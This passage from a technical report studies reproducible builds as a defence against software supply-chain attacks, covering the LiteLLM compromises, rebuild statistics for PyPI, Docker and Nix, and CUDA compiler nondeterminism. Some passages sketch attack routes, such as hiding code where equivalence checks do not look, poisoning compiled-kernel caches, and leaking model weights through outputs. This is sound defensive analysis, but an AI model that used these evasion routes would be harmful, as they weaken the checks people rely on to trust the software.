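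A second build could also have helped afterward, by checking whether other packages had been altered. If a distribution's build machines had installed the backdoored library, the attackers might have used it to alter packages built there. Reproducible Builds (2024) covers work in March of that year to validate Debian's build infrastructure because of this risk.

### Stolen credentials

LiteLLM lets programs use more than 100 language model services through one interface, so its servers often hold the keys to many AI accounts. It was compromised twice in 2026. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, attackers used a stolen token in March to upload malicious versions to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. A rebuild from the repository would have exposed these versions, because the project's source didn't produce them.

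The October attack relied on the master key to an internal tool, which LiteLLM had accidentally published in a file in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company removed the file but never revoked the key. The attacker used the key to reach the tool and take an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, writes that the attacker used stolen tokens both to push and to approve the malicious packages. LiteLLM's official release process then signed and published version 1.107.0.

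A rebuild from source would have differed from this version if a step in the release process inserted the attacker's code, but it would have matched if the attacker committed the code to the revision that rebuilders fetch. The signature was valid either way. LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March, but a second approval adds little protection when the attacker holds the approver's credentials.

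### Finding the source behind a package

Malka's test and any rebuild of LiteLLM need a repository revision to compare against. The revision a release came from is often hard to identify, because archives and packages contain files that the repository lacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of reproducibility research, discusses "phantom files", which are files in a package whose hashes match no file in the repository.

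Most phantom files have innocent explanations. Malka cites Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the download tool curl, who adds finished manuals and configuration scripts to its archives so that users need fewer tools to compile it. NixOS needed xz's archive, which includes a finished configuration script, because the program that generates the script depends on xz and couldn't run until xz was built. A check that rejected every phantom file would raise constant false alarms.

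Developers can instead make the archive reproducible, as the PostgreSQL database project does, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, did this for five programs he had released with care. He then tried the current version of xz, a year after the backdoor, but gave up because he couldn't recreate the maintainer's setup. The archive contained files from an unusual, modified version of a build tool, possibly from Arch Linux. There was no sign of anything malicious. Josefsson knew of nobody who regularly checked whether the xz or GCC archives came from their repositories.

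Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes *VCAligner*, in which Yan Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured the problem for 2,984 popular Python packages. The usual method is to look in the repository for a tag, a label such as "v2.1", that matches the package's version. This appeared to work for 85% of the packages. For the other 15%, an auditor would have had to look through more than 10.3 million commits, or recorded changes. VCAligner ignores tags and searches the repository's history for the files in the package, which cut the total to under 65,000 commits. The remaining differences are either added files or files with changed contents. An attacker can use either kind, and auditors can examine each separately.

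Even knowing the right commit may not be enough to verify a package. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) argue that a reproducible package is verifiable only if an outsider can start from the published package and find out which source, environment and instructions produced it. Debian's build machines record all three. Registries such as PyPI have no full record, because developers build packages however they like and upload the result.

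Solarin and colleagues tested 34,005 packages from the main registries for Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Their program uses public information to find each package's source and tools, rebuilds the package with the standard commands and compares the result with the published file. When it built the same package twice, the two copies were identical for at least 93% of packages in every registry. But it could verify only 25% to 80% of the sampled packages against the published files, depending on the registry and sample. Most of the failures evidently come from missing information rather than from randomness in the builds.

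In the mismatches examined, 61% of the causes were different versions of build tools or dependencies, files generated by the release process, or changes that process made to the source. Rerunning the original release process improved at most 4% of the packages tried.

Their results also weaken the case for relying on provenance attestations. Packages with attestations were easier to verify, but mainly because careful projects tend to have both attestations and verifiable builds. For the same set of packages, using the attestation to find the source raised the verified share by at most 3.6 percentage points. Some attestations named the commit that triggered the release process instead of the one that was published, because the process changed the version number and saved a new commit before publishing.

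The verification rates may even overstate how reproducible the packages are. Solarin and colleagues also count a package as verified if it differs only in details they believe cannot affect execution, such as documentation or version records. They caution that this doesn't prove that every ignored difference is harmless. A registry that adopted their method would verify many more packages, but people would again be deciding which differences matter.

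### What each additional builder is worth

A simple model assumes that the source is sound and that *n* builders must all produce the same file before a release. It covers the cases between the earlier estimates for three platforms, which ranged from one in a million to 1%, depending on how much the platforms shared.

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls any one builder through a weakness of that builder alone. If these break-ins are independent, the chance of controlling all of them is *p*ⁿ. Let *c* be the chance of a shared flaw that gives the attacker every builder at once. The attacker succeeds if the shared flaw exists, or if it doesn't and all *n* separate break-ins succeed:

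risk = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With p = 0.05, c = 0.01 and n = 3, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 0.0101. The shared flaw accounts for almost 99% of the total. The values of p and c are illustrative, since nobody has good measurements of either probability.

| Builders who must agree | Risk if c = 0.01 | Risk if c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0595 | 0.0510 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 0.0101 | 0.0011 |
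| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

Adding a second builder removes most of the risk. Going from three builders to five barely reduces it further, while making the shared flaw ten times less likely cuts the risk for three builders by almost 90%. A project with three builders should therefore focus on making them more different from each other.

The model slightly overestimates the risk from separate break-ins, because the altered files must also match to avoid detection. If two attackers each took over a builder and inserted different backdoors, the mismatch between their builds would expose the tampering.

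Requiring everyone to agree has a cost, which is that a single compromised builder can stop a release by submitting a false hash. A project can accept *k* matching results out of *n* instead. An attacker then needs *k* builders to get a bad file accepted, and n − k + 1 to block a good one. For three out of five independent builders, the chance of controlling enough to forge a match is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

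where the terms cover control of exactly three, four and five builders. The next table leaves out the shared flaw and keeps p = 0.05.

| Rule | Builders needed to forge | Chance | Builders needed to block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.0012 | 3 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.00003 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.0000003 | 1 | 0.23 |

Requiring three of five builders to agree, rather than three of three, makes a forgery about nine times as likely but cuts the chance of blocking from one in seven to about one in 860. Including the shared flaw at c = 0.01 raises the risk of forgery under the three-of-five rule to about 0.011, so the choice of rule matters less than what the builders share.

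A spy who wants to go unnoticed gains little from blocking a release, because a mismatch draws attention. But an attacker who is already exploiting a known flaw would benefit from delaying the fix. Honest builders who go offline or make mistakes can also block a release.

A project can release a file when enough builders report the same hash and still investigate every disagreement. If three of five builders must agree, three compromised builders could get a bad file released, but the two honest builders would still report a hash that didn't match. Investigating that mismatch may reveal the attack soon after the release.

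### What the builders may share

Builders in different countries can still depend on the same few services.

| What they share | How one failure affects everyone | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Toolchain | A corrupted compiler adds the same code to every build | Use unrelated compilers, or bootstrap from source |
| Dependency mirror | One server supplies the same altered library | Fix the hashes in advance and compare several mirrors |
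| Cloud provider | A stolen account or a flaw in the provider's isolation opens every machine | Use different providers and accounts |
| Administrators | One person, or one stolen password, controls every machine | Give no one access to more than one builder |
| Source server | Everyone fetches the same altered source | Check the revision's identifier against independent copies |

Mirrors can list conflicting copies of a package even without an attacker. Reproducible Builds (2025) relays a report from Felix Moessbauer of Siemens, who found Debian source packages that the snapshot mirrors listed several times under the same name and version but with different checksums. A .buildinfo file that records only names and versions can't identify which copy a build used. Two rebuilders could then get different files by accident, or an attacker could supply a false copy with the same name and version.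 Pinning the packages' hashes prevents this as long as whoever recorded them had a good copy.

Source servers are the hardest to separate because so many projects use GitHub. An attacker would have to compromise GitHub's infrastructure to alter its automatic snapshots, so Malka regards them as safer than a maintainer's archive. But the LiteLLM attacker needed only a stolen token to control what the repositories contained, and GitHub would have made an accurate snapshot of any malicious commit. Independent copies of the repository help if someone rewrites its history, but not if everyone copies a new commit that no trustworthy person has reviewed.

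Some projects try to avoid all these dependencies at once. FreeBSD's developers fully trust no single server, maintainer or compiler, according to a German article on the project's "zero-trust builds" that Reproducible Builds quotes. A smaller project may not manage that, but it can at least avoid having one administrator run every rebuilder.

### Checking before or after release

Bitcoin Core compares builds before each release, while Debian compares them after packages reach its unstable branch. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, rebuilds apps when it publishes them and tests whether the builds match.

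A later check may have little time to catch an attack. In the October LiteLLM attack, the malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours. Martin cites the security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads and found the attacker testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Even if a rebuild could have exposed the package, a volunteer's overnight build would have finished too late.

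SolarWinds' customers, by contrast, ran the backdoored software for months. A rebuild a week after release would have come too late for some of them but could have prevented most of the damage. Checks after release therefore work much better against attackers who spy over a long period than against those who steal passwords and leave.

Builds also become harder to reproduce over time. Denise Nanni and colleagues, whose study Reproducible Builds summarized in July 2026, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those still matched, so they could confirm only about 78% of the original results. Missing dependencies caused three-quarters of the failed builds. An organization that might need to investigate an old release should save its dependencies along with the source.

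Registries are unlikely to block every unverified package soon, because they would have to turn away many harmless ones. Solarin and colleagues suggest that registries start with warnings, then require closer matches for popular or security-sensitive packages. Users could set stricter rules for what they install. This seems sensible, although people will learn to ignore a warning that appears on most packages.

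### Getting the file that was checked

Even a matching build doesn't help a user if an attacker who controls the download server sends that user a different file.

*Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) simulated such a server for 25 package managers, the programs that download and install software. Only two, Go and vcpkg, verified every package they downloaded. Nine others did so if the project had a lockfile, a list of exact versions and hashes from an earlier installation. Another five, including Python's pip, needed extra steps. Only Go checked signatures by default. A lockfile doesn't help if the earlier installation was bad, because it preserves the bad file's hash.

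Transparency logs address attacks that target a single user. The publisher adds every release's hash to a public list, and the user's software refuses any file whose hash isn't on it. To get a false file accepted, an attacker has to put its hash on the list, where rebuilders can see it and try to reproduce the file. Cryptographic checks let anyone confirm that a newer copy of the list still contains everything in an older one, so the operator can't delete an entry unnoticed.

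Someone has to read the log, since the malicious LiteLLM release would have appeared in such a log as an ordinary new version. An operator could also show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare what they receive. For the Go programming language, Andrew Ayer runs a monitoring service at sourcespotter.com that does much of this work without relying on Google's infrastructure. Reproducible Builds reports that the service checks whether Go's public log gives everyone consistent information, records every package version, and rebuilds the published Go compilers from source. Together these come close to what a careful user would want, since the log shows which files exist and the rebuild tests whether they match the source.

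Few other projects have both parts. Reproducible Builds' *Sharing certifications* mentions an append-only log for binaries as an idea that needs more research. After a conference in October 2025, Debian contributors started a wiki page about how such a log might work for Debian.

Sometimes the distributor changes the file openly. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, lets people compare its Android app with their own build. In October 2025, the Signal developer Greyson Parrelli reported that Google's Play Store had begun adding attributes to some of the app's XML files, which describe languages and other resources. Signal's comparison script already ignored signature files, but it couldn't safely ignore the changed XML files because they also contain parts of the app. Parrelli saw no reasonable alternative to examining the differences inside them, but was reluctant to complicate a script that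 people can currently read and understand.

The added attributes are probably harmless. But each exception in the script gives an attacker a place to try hiding a change, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* warns that a one-bit difference can be enough for an attack. Google could restore an exact comparison by publishing its changes separately, as Bitcoin Core's key holders do with their signatures. Anyone could then apply them to a clean build of Signal and check that the result is identical to the app on their phone.

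## How much of the Python and PyTorch stack can be rebuilt exactly

Much of the software that runs AI models is written in Python and depends on packages from PyPI. Companies often ship this software as a container image, together with the system files it needs. To check a server that runs such an image, a rebuilder would have to rebuild the Python packages, PyTorch and the image exactly. Researchers have measured how often Python packages and images can be rebuilt exactly, and their results range from 0% to 98%.

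### Popular packages on PyPI

Most Python users install wheels, which are archives containing a package's code and a folder of metadata. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried to rebuild the wheels for 12,180 recent releases of 2,447 popular packages using two automatic tools, Macaron from Oracle and OSS Rebuild from Google. Each tool looks for the repository and revision behind a release, works out how to build it and runs the build. Dietrich and White then compared each new wheel's hash with that of the wheel on PyPI.

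Neither tool builds packages with compiled parts, so the study left out 1,731 releases that had them.

| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases tried | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Releases rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical to the wheel on PyPI | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Identical, as a share of those rebuilt | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Identical, as a share of those tried | 10.5% | 10.8% |

The two tools did about equally well on the whole sample. OSS Rebuild has a higher rate among completed rebuilds because it completed fewer of them. It stops when PyPI has no suitable wheel for comparison, whereas Macaron built 470 such releases anyway.

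Macaron failed most often because it couldn't identify the source repository. There were also failures with LiteLLM, an AI tool that people would particularly want to check because attackers compromised it twice in 2026. OSS Rebuild did not support the build tool that LiteLLM 1.83.13 used, and Macaron could not build a test version of LiteLLM 1.84.0 because it lacked one exact version of a build dependency.

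A better tool can find many more matches. Solarin and colleagues compared their program with Google's OSS Rebuild on 100 PyPI packages that OSS Rebuild officially supports, ignoring differences they considered harmless. Their program verified 66 and OSS Rebuild verified 26. But on 100 popular packages that OSS Rebuild doesn't officially support, their program verified only 23 and OSS Rebuild only 25, and neither could verify 71 of them.

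### Building the same package twice

In *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues ran an easier test. They built 4,000 randomly chosen PyPI packages repeatedly on one machine, changing conditions such as the clock, language settings and default file permissions. Only 12.2% of the packages produced the same file every time. Timestamps affected about 88% of them, and many of the archives also recorded file permissions.

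When the researchers patched the packaging tools to fix these values, the rate rose to 98% without any work from the packages' own developers. A company that builds its Python packages itself could patch its tools once and then compare builds from several of its own machines.

The 98% figure doesn't show how much of PyPI outsiders could match, because Benedetti and colleagues chose not to compare their files with the published ones. To do so, they would have needed to know the right source revision and the developer's exact tools. They cite an earlier test of Debian that matched only about 30% of the published packages, even though more than 95% passed the stress test. Debian has since closed most of that gap using its .buildinfo files, which have no equivalent on PyPI.

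### Container images

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) studied Docker, the most widely used tool for making container images. A Docker image is built from a Dockerfile, a list of steps such as "start from this base image" and "install these packages". The sample covered GitHub repositories with at least five stars and a Dockerfile that changed in 2024. Solarin built each image twice on the same platform, and only 2.7% of the pairs were identical. Fixing the timestamps raised the share to 21.3%.

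Many of the remaining differences came from files that the finished program doesn't need. System logs differed in 43% of the images that still didn't match, and caches or databases differed in 37%. Developers can remove these files with a line or two in the Dockerfile. Compiled code differed in 20% of the images, and those differences take more work to fix. In about 13%, files specific to the application differed, including AI models that the build had downloaded.

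These pairs of builds ran close together in time. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) instead retried 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built. None of the new images had the same hash as its original, partly because none of the projects had set their timestamps to a fixed value. Even when the researchers ignored timestamps and compared the contents of each file, only four images matched.

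The old and new images also often contained different software. Of the 1,096 pairs whose installed packages could be listed, only 70 had the same packages in the same versions. A Dockerfile that specifies the latest version of a library installs whichever version is current on the day of the build. Someone who rebuilds an AI server from such a Dockerfile may therefore be testing a different version of PyTorch from the one in use.

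### Why Nix does so much better

Nix packages can be rebuilt exactly far more often than PyPI wheels or Docker images, though less often than Debian packages, which reached about 97% in forky. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) puts Nix's rate at over 90% of more than 80,000 packages. It cites *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025), whose latest snapshot, from April 2023, was slightly smaller, at about 75,600 packages. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) extends that study and reports 93% for a December 2024 snapshot of about 110,000 packages.

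The researchers rebuilt each package and compared it with the copy that Nix's build service had originally made, often years earlier and on different machines. This is a harder test than building twice in a row, but it was easier than the PyPI test in other ways. Nix's recipes specify the source and every dependency by hash, so the researchers didn't have to guess them and could download the original source and compiled dependencies from Nix's archive. They also tested only packages for which the archive still had a finished build.

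The share of packages that can be rebuilt exactly varies widely between programming languages. Nearly all of Nix's Perl packages have matched throughout, but only about 48% of its Haskell packages did in 2024, because the Haskell compiler doesn't produce the same machine code every time. Haskell accounted for 70% of the mismatches in the latest snapshot. In the April 2023 snapshot, 98% of Python packages matched. Nix builds these packages itself with standard settings instead of using the wheels on PyPI, so one group controls the tools for all of them, and one mistake can affect many of them. In June 2020, an update to pip, Python's package installer, changed how it compiled Python files in advance, and the share of matching Python packages fell to 6%. It had recovered by the next snapshot, about four months later.

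Only 35% of packages matched in the 2015 snapshots, so Nix's method doesn't guarantee identical files by itself. The researchers credit the later improvement to years of repairs, both in Nix and in widely used tools.

| What researchers rebuilt | What they compared it with | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Popular PyPI releases without compiled parts | The wheel on PyPI | 15.4% and 19.1% of completed rebuilds |
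| Random PyPI packages | Other builds on the same machine under changed conditions | 12.2%, or 98% with patched tools |
| Docker images from GitHub projects | A second build on the same platform | 2.7%, or 21.3% with fixed timestamps |
| Docker images from 2023 | The original image | 0% |
| Nix packages from December 2024 | The original build | 93% |

A Docker image can contain hundreds of packages, and a single differing log file makes the whole image count as a failure, so this table does not show that Nix packages are 34 times as reproducible as Docker images.

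### Accepting wheels that differ harmlessly

If a security team investigated every rebuilt wheel that differed from the one on PyPI, it would have to look at more than 80% of them. Dietrich and White expect people in that position to start ignoring the alarms. They propose accepting wheels that are equivalent, meaning that the differences cannot change what the package does. Their tool, daleq4py, compares two wheels in four steps:

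1. It turns each wheel into a database of simple facts. One fact might record that the metadata names setuptools 75.6.0 as the build tool, and another might record the hash of a file.
2. It applies a set of rules that remove or rewrite facts that shouldn't matter, and notes which rule produced each new fact.
3. It strips out those notes, which leaves a plain text summary of each wheel.
4. It compares the two summaries.

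If norm(w) is the summary of a wheel w, the test is whether

norm(published wheel) = norm(rebuilt wheel).

For Python files, daleq4py analyzes the code and hashes a version without comments or formatting. It ignores the name and version of the build tool if the tool is on a list of known tools. It also ignores RECORD, a metadata file that lists the hash of every other file in the wheel, because any small difference elsewhere changes RECORD too, and daleq4py hashes the files itself. Other rules deal with line endings, the location of license files and the version of the metadata format.

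Dietrich and White applied this test to rebuilds whose Python source they had already matched to the published wheel. Of these, 3,588 of Macaron's 5,960 rebuilds (60.2%) and 4,374 of OSS Rebuild's 5,541 (78.9%) passed. That is three to four times as many as passed the exact comparison, but only 34% and 42% of all 10,449 releases.

An attacker who knows daleq4py's rules could try to hide something in the parts it ignores. Dietrich and White consider this concern "largely unjustified", because they designed the rules to remove only information that doesn't affect behavior. They checked this by careful review and have no machine-checked proof.

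Ignoring the name of the build tool seems safe, but ignoring comments is less clearly so. A Python program can open its own source file and read the comments in it, so an attacker who controlled the build machine could put malicious code in a comment, where daleq4py wouldn't detect it. Some other code would still have to extract and run it, and if the attacker added that code during the build, the comparison would detect it. The attacker would first need to get the extraction code past the source reviewers, much as the xz attacker hid half of a backdoor in the repository as test data. A false entry in RECORD might also make pip delete the wrong files when it uninstalls a package, because pip uses RECORD to decide which files to delete.

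These gaps are narrow compared with those in looser tests. The loosest comparison that Solarin and colleagues use allows differences in METADATA, the file that lists a package's dependencies, and in generated files called `_version.py`. If it skips these files completely, an attacker could add a malicious dependency to METADATA or put malicious code in `_version.py`, which Python runs whenever the package imports it, and still pass the comparison. Daleq4py compares the code in every Python file and the list of dependencies, after standardizing details such as capitalization and quotation marks.

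Malka and colleagues argue from their Nix results that relaxing the standard may not be necessary. That seems right for future releases, because better packaging tools and a record of each build could make exact matches normal on PyPI too. But nobody can change how the wheels already on PyPI were built, so for many of those, equivalence is the best check available.

### How old releases stop building

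A release that can be rebuilt exactly today may not be in five years. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 83% of 18,904 once-reproducible app versions could still be built, and that 94% of those were still reproducible. Missing dependencies were the main cause of failure. Older versions failed more often, and in 10% of the failures the app's own source code had disappeared.

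An ordinary user would probably have done worse than the researchers, who recreated four generations of F-Droid's build system, each with its own version of Debian and Java, and chose one for each app based on its publication date. They also repaired some failures by hand. Among the apps that built but no longer matched, some included a newer version of a library, and others contained extra code because a different Java compiler had built them.

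Among apps that could be built, age made little difference to whether the result matched. Nix avoids most of this decay by keeping copies of what its builds download, and more than 99% of its packages could still be rebuilt in nearly every snapshot going back to 2015. That rate depends on the archive. Malka and colleagues calculated that if all the dependencies had to be rebuilt too, an average of about 36% of packages in 18 of the 29 snapshots would have failed because a dependency failed. Slightly more than half of those failures came from unreliable builds that succeeded on another try.

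### PyTorch

None of these rates is a good guide to PyTorch, because most of it is compiled code. The studies seem to disagree about how much compiled code affects reproducibility. Benedetti and colleagues compared 4,000 PyPI packages that had compiled parts with 4,000 that had none, and found almost the same rate in both groups. Solarin and colleagues found that wheels with compiled parts matched their published versions far less often than pure Python wheels did.

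Both results can be true because Benedetti and colleagues used the same compiler for every build, while an outsider has to find out which compiler and settings the developer used. Even a small difference in version can matter. In an example from Solarin and colleagues, the developers of tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python-like code into C, but the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different C files. The main difficulty with PyTorch is therefore likely to be copying its toolchain, at least for the parts that run on ordinary processors.

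Linux distributions have had mixed results with those parts. In 2021, Guix's builds of PyTorch did not match because of `libtorch_cpu.so`, the large library that contains most of PyTorch's CPU routines. Debian's PyTorch package was marked as reproducible in March 2025, which suggests that a very large C++ library need not prevent a reproducible build. But that package supports only CPUs. Debian keeps its CUDA version in a separate package, outside its main collection, because it depends on closed NVIDIA software. The result also applies only to Debian's own build, and most people who run AI models install the official wheel, which PyTorch's developers compile separately with different tools and settings.

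Building the official GPU wheel from source involves several other projects. The wheel includes copies of libraries that a Linux distribution would normally supply separately. It also uses MAGMA, a library for linear algebra on GPUs, which has to be compiled first. PyTorch relies on Triton, a compiler for GPU code, and each version of Triton needs one exact revision of LLVM, a large collection of compiler components. Triton's usual build downloads a ready-made copy of that revision. A rebuilder can do the same, which saves a lot of time, but then everyone shares the same precompiled LLVM. Avoiding that means compiling LLVM as well. (The GPU code inside PyTorch adds further difficulties and most of the cost.)

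Someone who reproduced the PyTorch wheel exactly would still need to check the packages installed alongside it. Dietrich and White mention a 2022 attack on PyTorch's nightly versions (daily test releases). These depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. The attacker had not changed PyTorch's own wheel, so rebuilding PyTorch alone would not have revealed the attack.

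## CUDA: what stops identical GPU binaries and what rebuilding costs

The GPU code is the hardest part of PyTorch to rebuild exactly. PyTorch's developers write much of this code in CUDA, and NVIDIA's CUDA compiler can produce a different file each time it compiles the same source. A server may also compile some GPU code while it runs, which keeps that code out of the file that rebuilders compare. The GPU code also depends on libraries and drivers that NVIDIA supplies only in compiled form.

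### How nvcc compiles a file

A CUDA source file mixes ordinary C++ for the host, the server's main processor, with functions for the device, the GPU. According to NVIDIA's compiler documentation, a program called nvcc coordinates the work:

1. nvcc prepares a copy of the source for the device, and NVIDIA's own compiler turns the GPU functions into PTX, an intermediate code that can serve several types of GPU.
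2. An assembler called ptxas translates the PTX into a cubin, the final machine code for one type of GPU. The type for NVIDIA's H100, for example, is sm_90.
3. nvcc packs the cubins, and often the PTX too, into a container called a fatbin.
4. nvcc prepares a second copy of the source for the host, replaces CUDA's special syntax with standard C++, and embeds the fatbin.
5. An ordinary compiler such as GCC turns this copy into a host object file, and a linker joins the object files into a program or library.

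Since the fatbin is inside the host object, any difference in the GPU code changes the hash of the whole library. Rebuilders need the same CUDA version as the original builder. NVIDIA warns that nvcc's internal steps may change with any release, and the default fatbin compression method can change too.

### A variable whose name changes

A user of NVIDIA's developer forum reported in *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used* that compiling foo.cu twice with CUDA 12.6 produced different object files, with hashes beginning 1427f8aa and b9638413. The file defined one constant inside an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that keeps names private to one file. Without the anonymous namespace, the builds matched.

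Two files may each have a private variable called MyVariable, so the compiler adds a string to make each name unique. Here the string ended in 37308 the first time and 37378 the second. An unofficial analysis of NVIDIA's compiler, *Module ID & Registration*, describes how it puts the string together, and the description fits the forum example:

| Part of the string | Where it probably comes from |
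|---|---|
| 432e6cba | Checksum of the compiler options |
| 6 | Length of the file name |
| foo_cu | The file name |
| a222da5b | Checksum that includes the working directory and a file date |
| 37308, then 37378 | Process ID, which changes with every run |

Without the process ID, two simultaneous compilations of the same file could produce the same string, and the program might then mix up their GPU code. But including the ID means that two honest builders' outputs will almost never match.

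### What --frandom-seed fixes

According to NVIDIA's release notes, CUDA 12.9 added an option for this kind of problem, `--frandom-seed`. The option probably dates from around May 2025, since the matching Python package came out on 5 May (NVIDIA, *cuda-bindings 12.9.0 Release notes*, 2025). It is still listed in the July 2026 manual for CUDA 13.4 (NVIDIA, 2026).

The compiler uses the seed in place of random numbers when it creates symbol and variable names. If the seed is a number, the compiler uses it directly. Otherwise, it converts the text into a 32-bit checksum. It also passes the seed to GCC or Clang, which have an option of the same name. NVIDIA says this can produce identical PTX and object files.

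Users have to give each file a different seed, or private names in different files could clash. The usual suggestion for GCC is the file's name, but that may not be unique in a large project where several directories contain a utils.cu. The path from the top of the source tree is safer, and every rebuilder will have the same one. Two paths could still have the same checksum, but for 1,000 files the chance of any such pair is about 1 in 8,600.

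The option probably fixes the foo.cu failure, though NVIDIA doesn't list that failure among the compiler bugs fixed in 12.9. In the unofficial analysis, a token replaces the file date in the string, and the compiler converts the token the same way NVIDIA says it converts the seed. If the token is the seed, the option replaces the file date but may leave the process ID in the string. The analysis is inconsistent on this point. According to its text, the compiler always adds the ID, but its reconstructed code omits the ID when there is a token.

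That code also includes the working directory in the checksum, even with a token. A team should therefore test the option by compiling foo.cu twice in one directory and once in another, which takes a few minutes. If only the third file differs, the builders can agree to compile in the same directory.

### Temporary files, install paths and detected GPUs

nvcc writes intermediate files as it works, and the name of one can end up in the object file. The forum user avoided random paths with `--keep`, which saves the intermediate files. NVIDIA also offers `--objdir-as-tempdir`, which puts them in the same directory as the object file so that the embedded name stays the same. This is a real help, because Reproducible Builds knows of no general solution for temporary paths and recommends fixing the tool that embeds them.

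Builders might try to control process IDs by running nvcc in a sandbox that always starts counting from the same number, but each sandbox then needs its own temporary directory. In *Avoid generating temp files in /tmp while nvcc compiling*, a user describes sandboxes that each numbered their processes from zero but shared one temporary directory. Because nvcc apparently named its temporary files after the process IDs, compilations in different sandboxes occasionally overwrote each other's files.

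The compiler's location can also get into the output. According to Nixpkgs, the Nix package collection, since CUDA 12.8 the path to the nvcc compiler has ended up in the GPU section of NCCL, a library that GPUs use to exchange data. Nix removes the path after the build. Other rebuilders could install CUDA in the same place instead.

With `-arch=native`, nvcc compiles only for the GPUs in the build machine, so the same command gives an sm_90 cubin on a server with H100s and an sm_80 cubin on one with A100s. On a machine without a GPU, nvcc prints a warning and uses its default, sm_75. A project that wants matching builds has to name its GPU types instead, which also saves money because rebuilders then don't need the GPUs.

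### Code that the server compiles for itself

A match covers only the code in the file. If a developer doesn't name a GPU type, nvcc produces an sm_75 cubin along with PTX. An H100 can't run that cubin, so when the program starts, NVIDIA's driver translates the PTX into new machine code. This code handles the model weights, although no rebuilder has compared it.

There are several other ways for this to happen:

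| Route | What rebuilders can compare | What happens on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded PTX | The PTX | NVIDIA's driver translates it for the GPU present |
| NVRTC | CUDA source stored as text, or the code that writes it | NVIDIA's NVRTC library compiles it |
| Triton | GPU functions written in a form of Python | Triton turns them into PTX, and ptxas finishes the job |
| torch.compile | The model's Python code | PyTorch writes new Triton or C++ code for the model and has it compiled |

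In an NVRTC example from NVIDIA, a program contains the source of a small function as text, detects which GPU is present, and compiles the function for that GPU. With torch.compile, even the source of the GPU functions may not exist until the server is running. According to Debian's PyTorch package, PyTorch needs development tools to compile C++ extensions while it runs, so a server may have to contain a compiler, which security teams often prefer to leave out.

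Triton and torch.compile can also autotune, which means compiling several versions of a function, timing each on the GPU and keeping the fastest. Small differences in timing can change which version is fastest, so two servers with the same files and GPUs could run different machine code. Yang and Deng (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that an autotuner may search hundreds of configurations but has no way to identify which give identical numbers.

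The rebuild is still useful. If rebuilders have confirmed the PTX or source, and the server has the expected copy of each compiler, an attacker has to interfere on the server itself. The weak point may be the cache of compiled functions that Triton and torch.compile save to disk to make the next start faster. Someone who could write to the cache directory might replace a function without changing any file that the company checks.

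A malicious GPU function normally can't open a network connection. But it reads the weights and writes the numbers that the server turns into answers, so it might hide small pieces of the weights in those answers. Host code can do far more damage, so a team that can't do everything at once has reason to make the host code match first.

### Compiling it beforehand

Ahead-of-time compilation moves this work back into the build. A company would run the autotuner on test machines, save the settings it chose with the source code, and have every builder compile the GPU functions with those settings. The cubins would then be part of the compared file. The company would leave out the PTX and turn off run-time compilation on its servers, so a missing function would cause an error instead of a new compilation.

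The company could still autotune before each release, so it might lose little speed. Rebuilders would have to accept the saved settings or repeat the tuning on a GPU, but an attacker could do little by changing a setting such as the size of the blocks a matrix is divided into. NVIDIA now has similar files for its own compilers. The nvcc option `--apply-controls` reads a file of optimizations for a particular workload, and a rebuilder would need the same file. The option is experimental, and NVIDIA tells users to expect failures.

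The price is mostly lost flexibility:

- Each type of GPU adds compilation time and makes the file larger. ptxas lists 23 GPU targets, though a company that owns two types of GPU needs only two of them.
- torch.compile often produces functions for particular input sizes. A company with four models, two GPU types and five ranges of input length might need 40 sets of functions.
- Without PTX, the program won't run on a new generation of GPUs until the company releases a new build.

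The file can even become too large to link. In *pytorch and CUDA* (2023), a Debian packager describes a PyTorch build that failed while linking, possibly because of the GPU code, and considers dropping support for old GPUs. Companies with only recent GPUs could do this without losing support for any hardware they use.

### What customers can rebuild and what they can only pin

Outsiders can't rebuild a vendor binary. They can pin it, which means recording the hash of one copy and refusing any other.

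| Component | What it does | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, Triton, NCCL | Run the model, compile GPU functions, connect GPUs | Rebuild from source |
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | Connect the operating system's kernel to the GPU | Rebuild from source |
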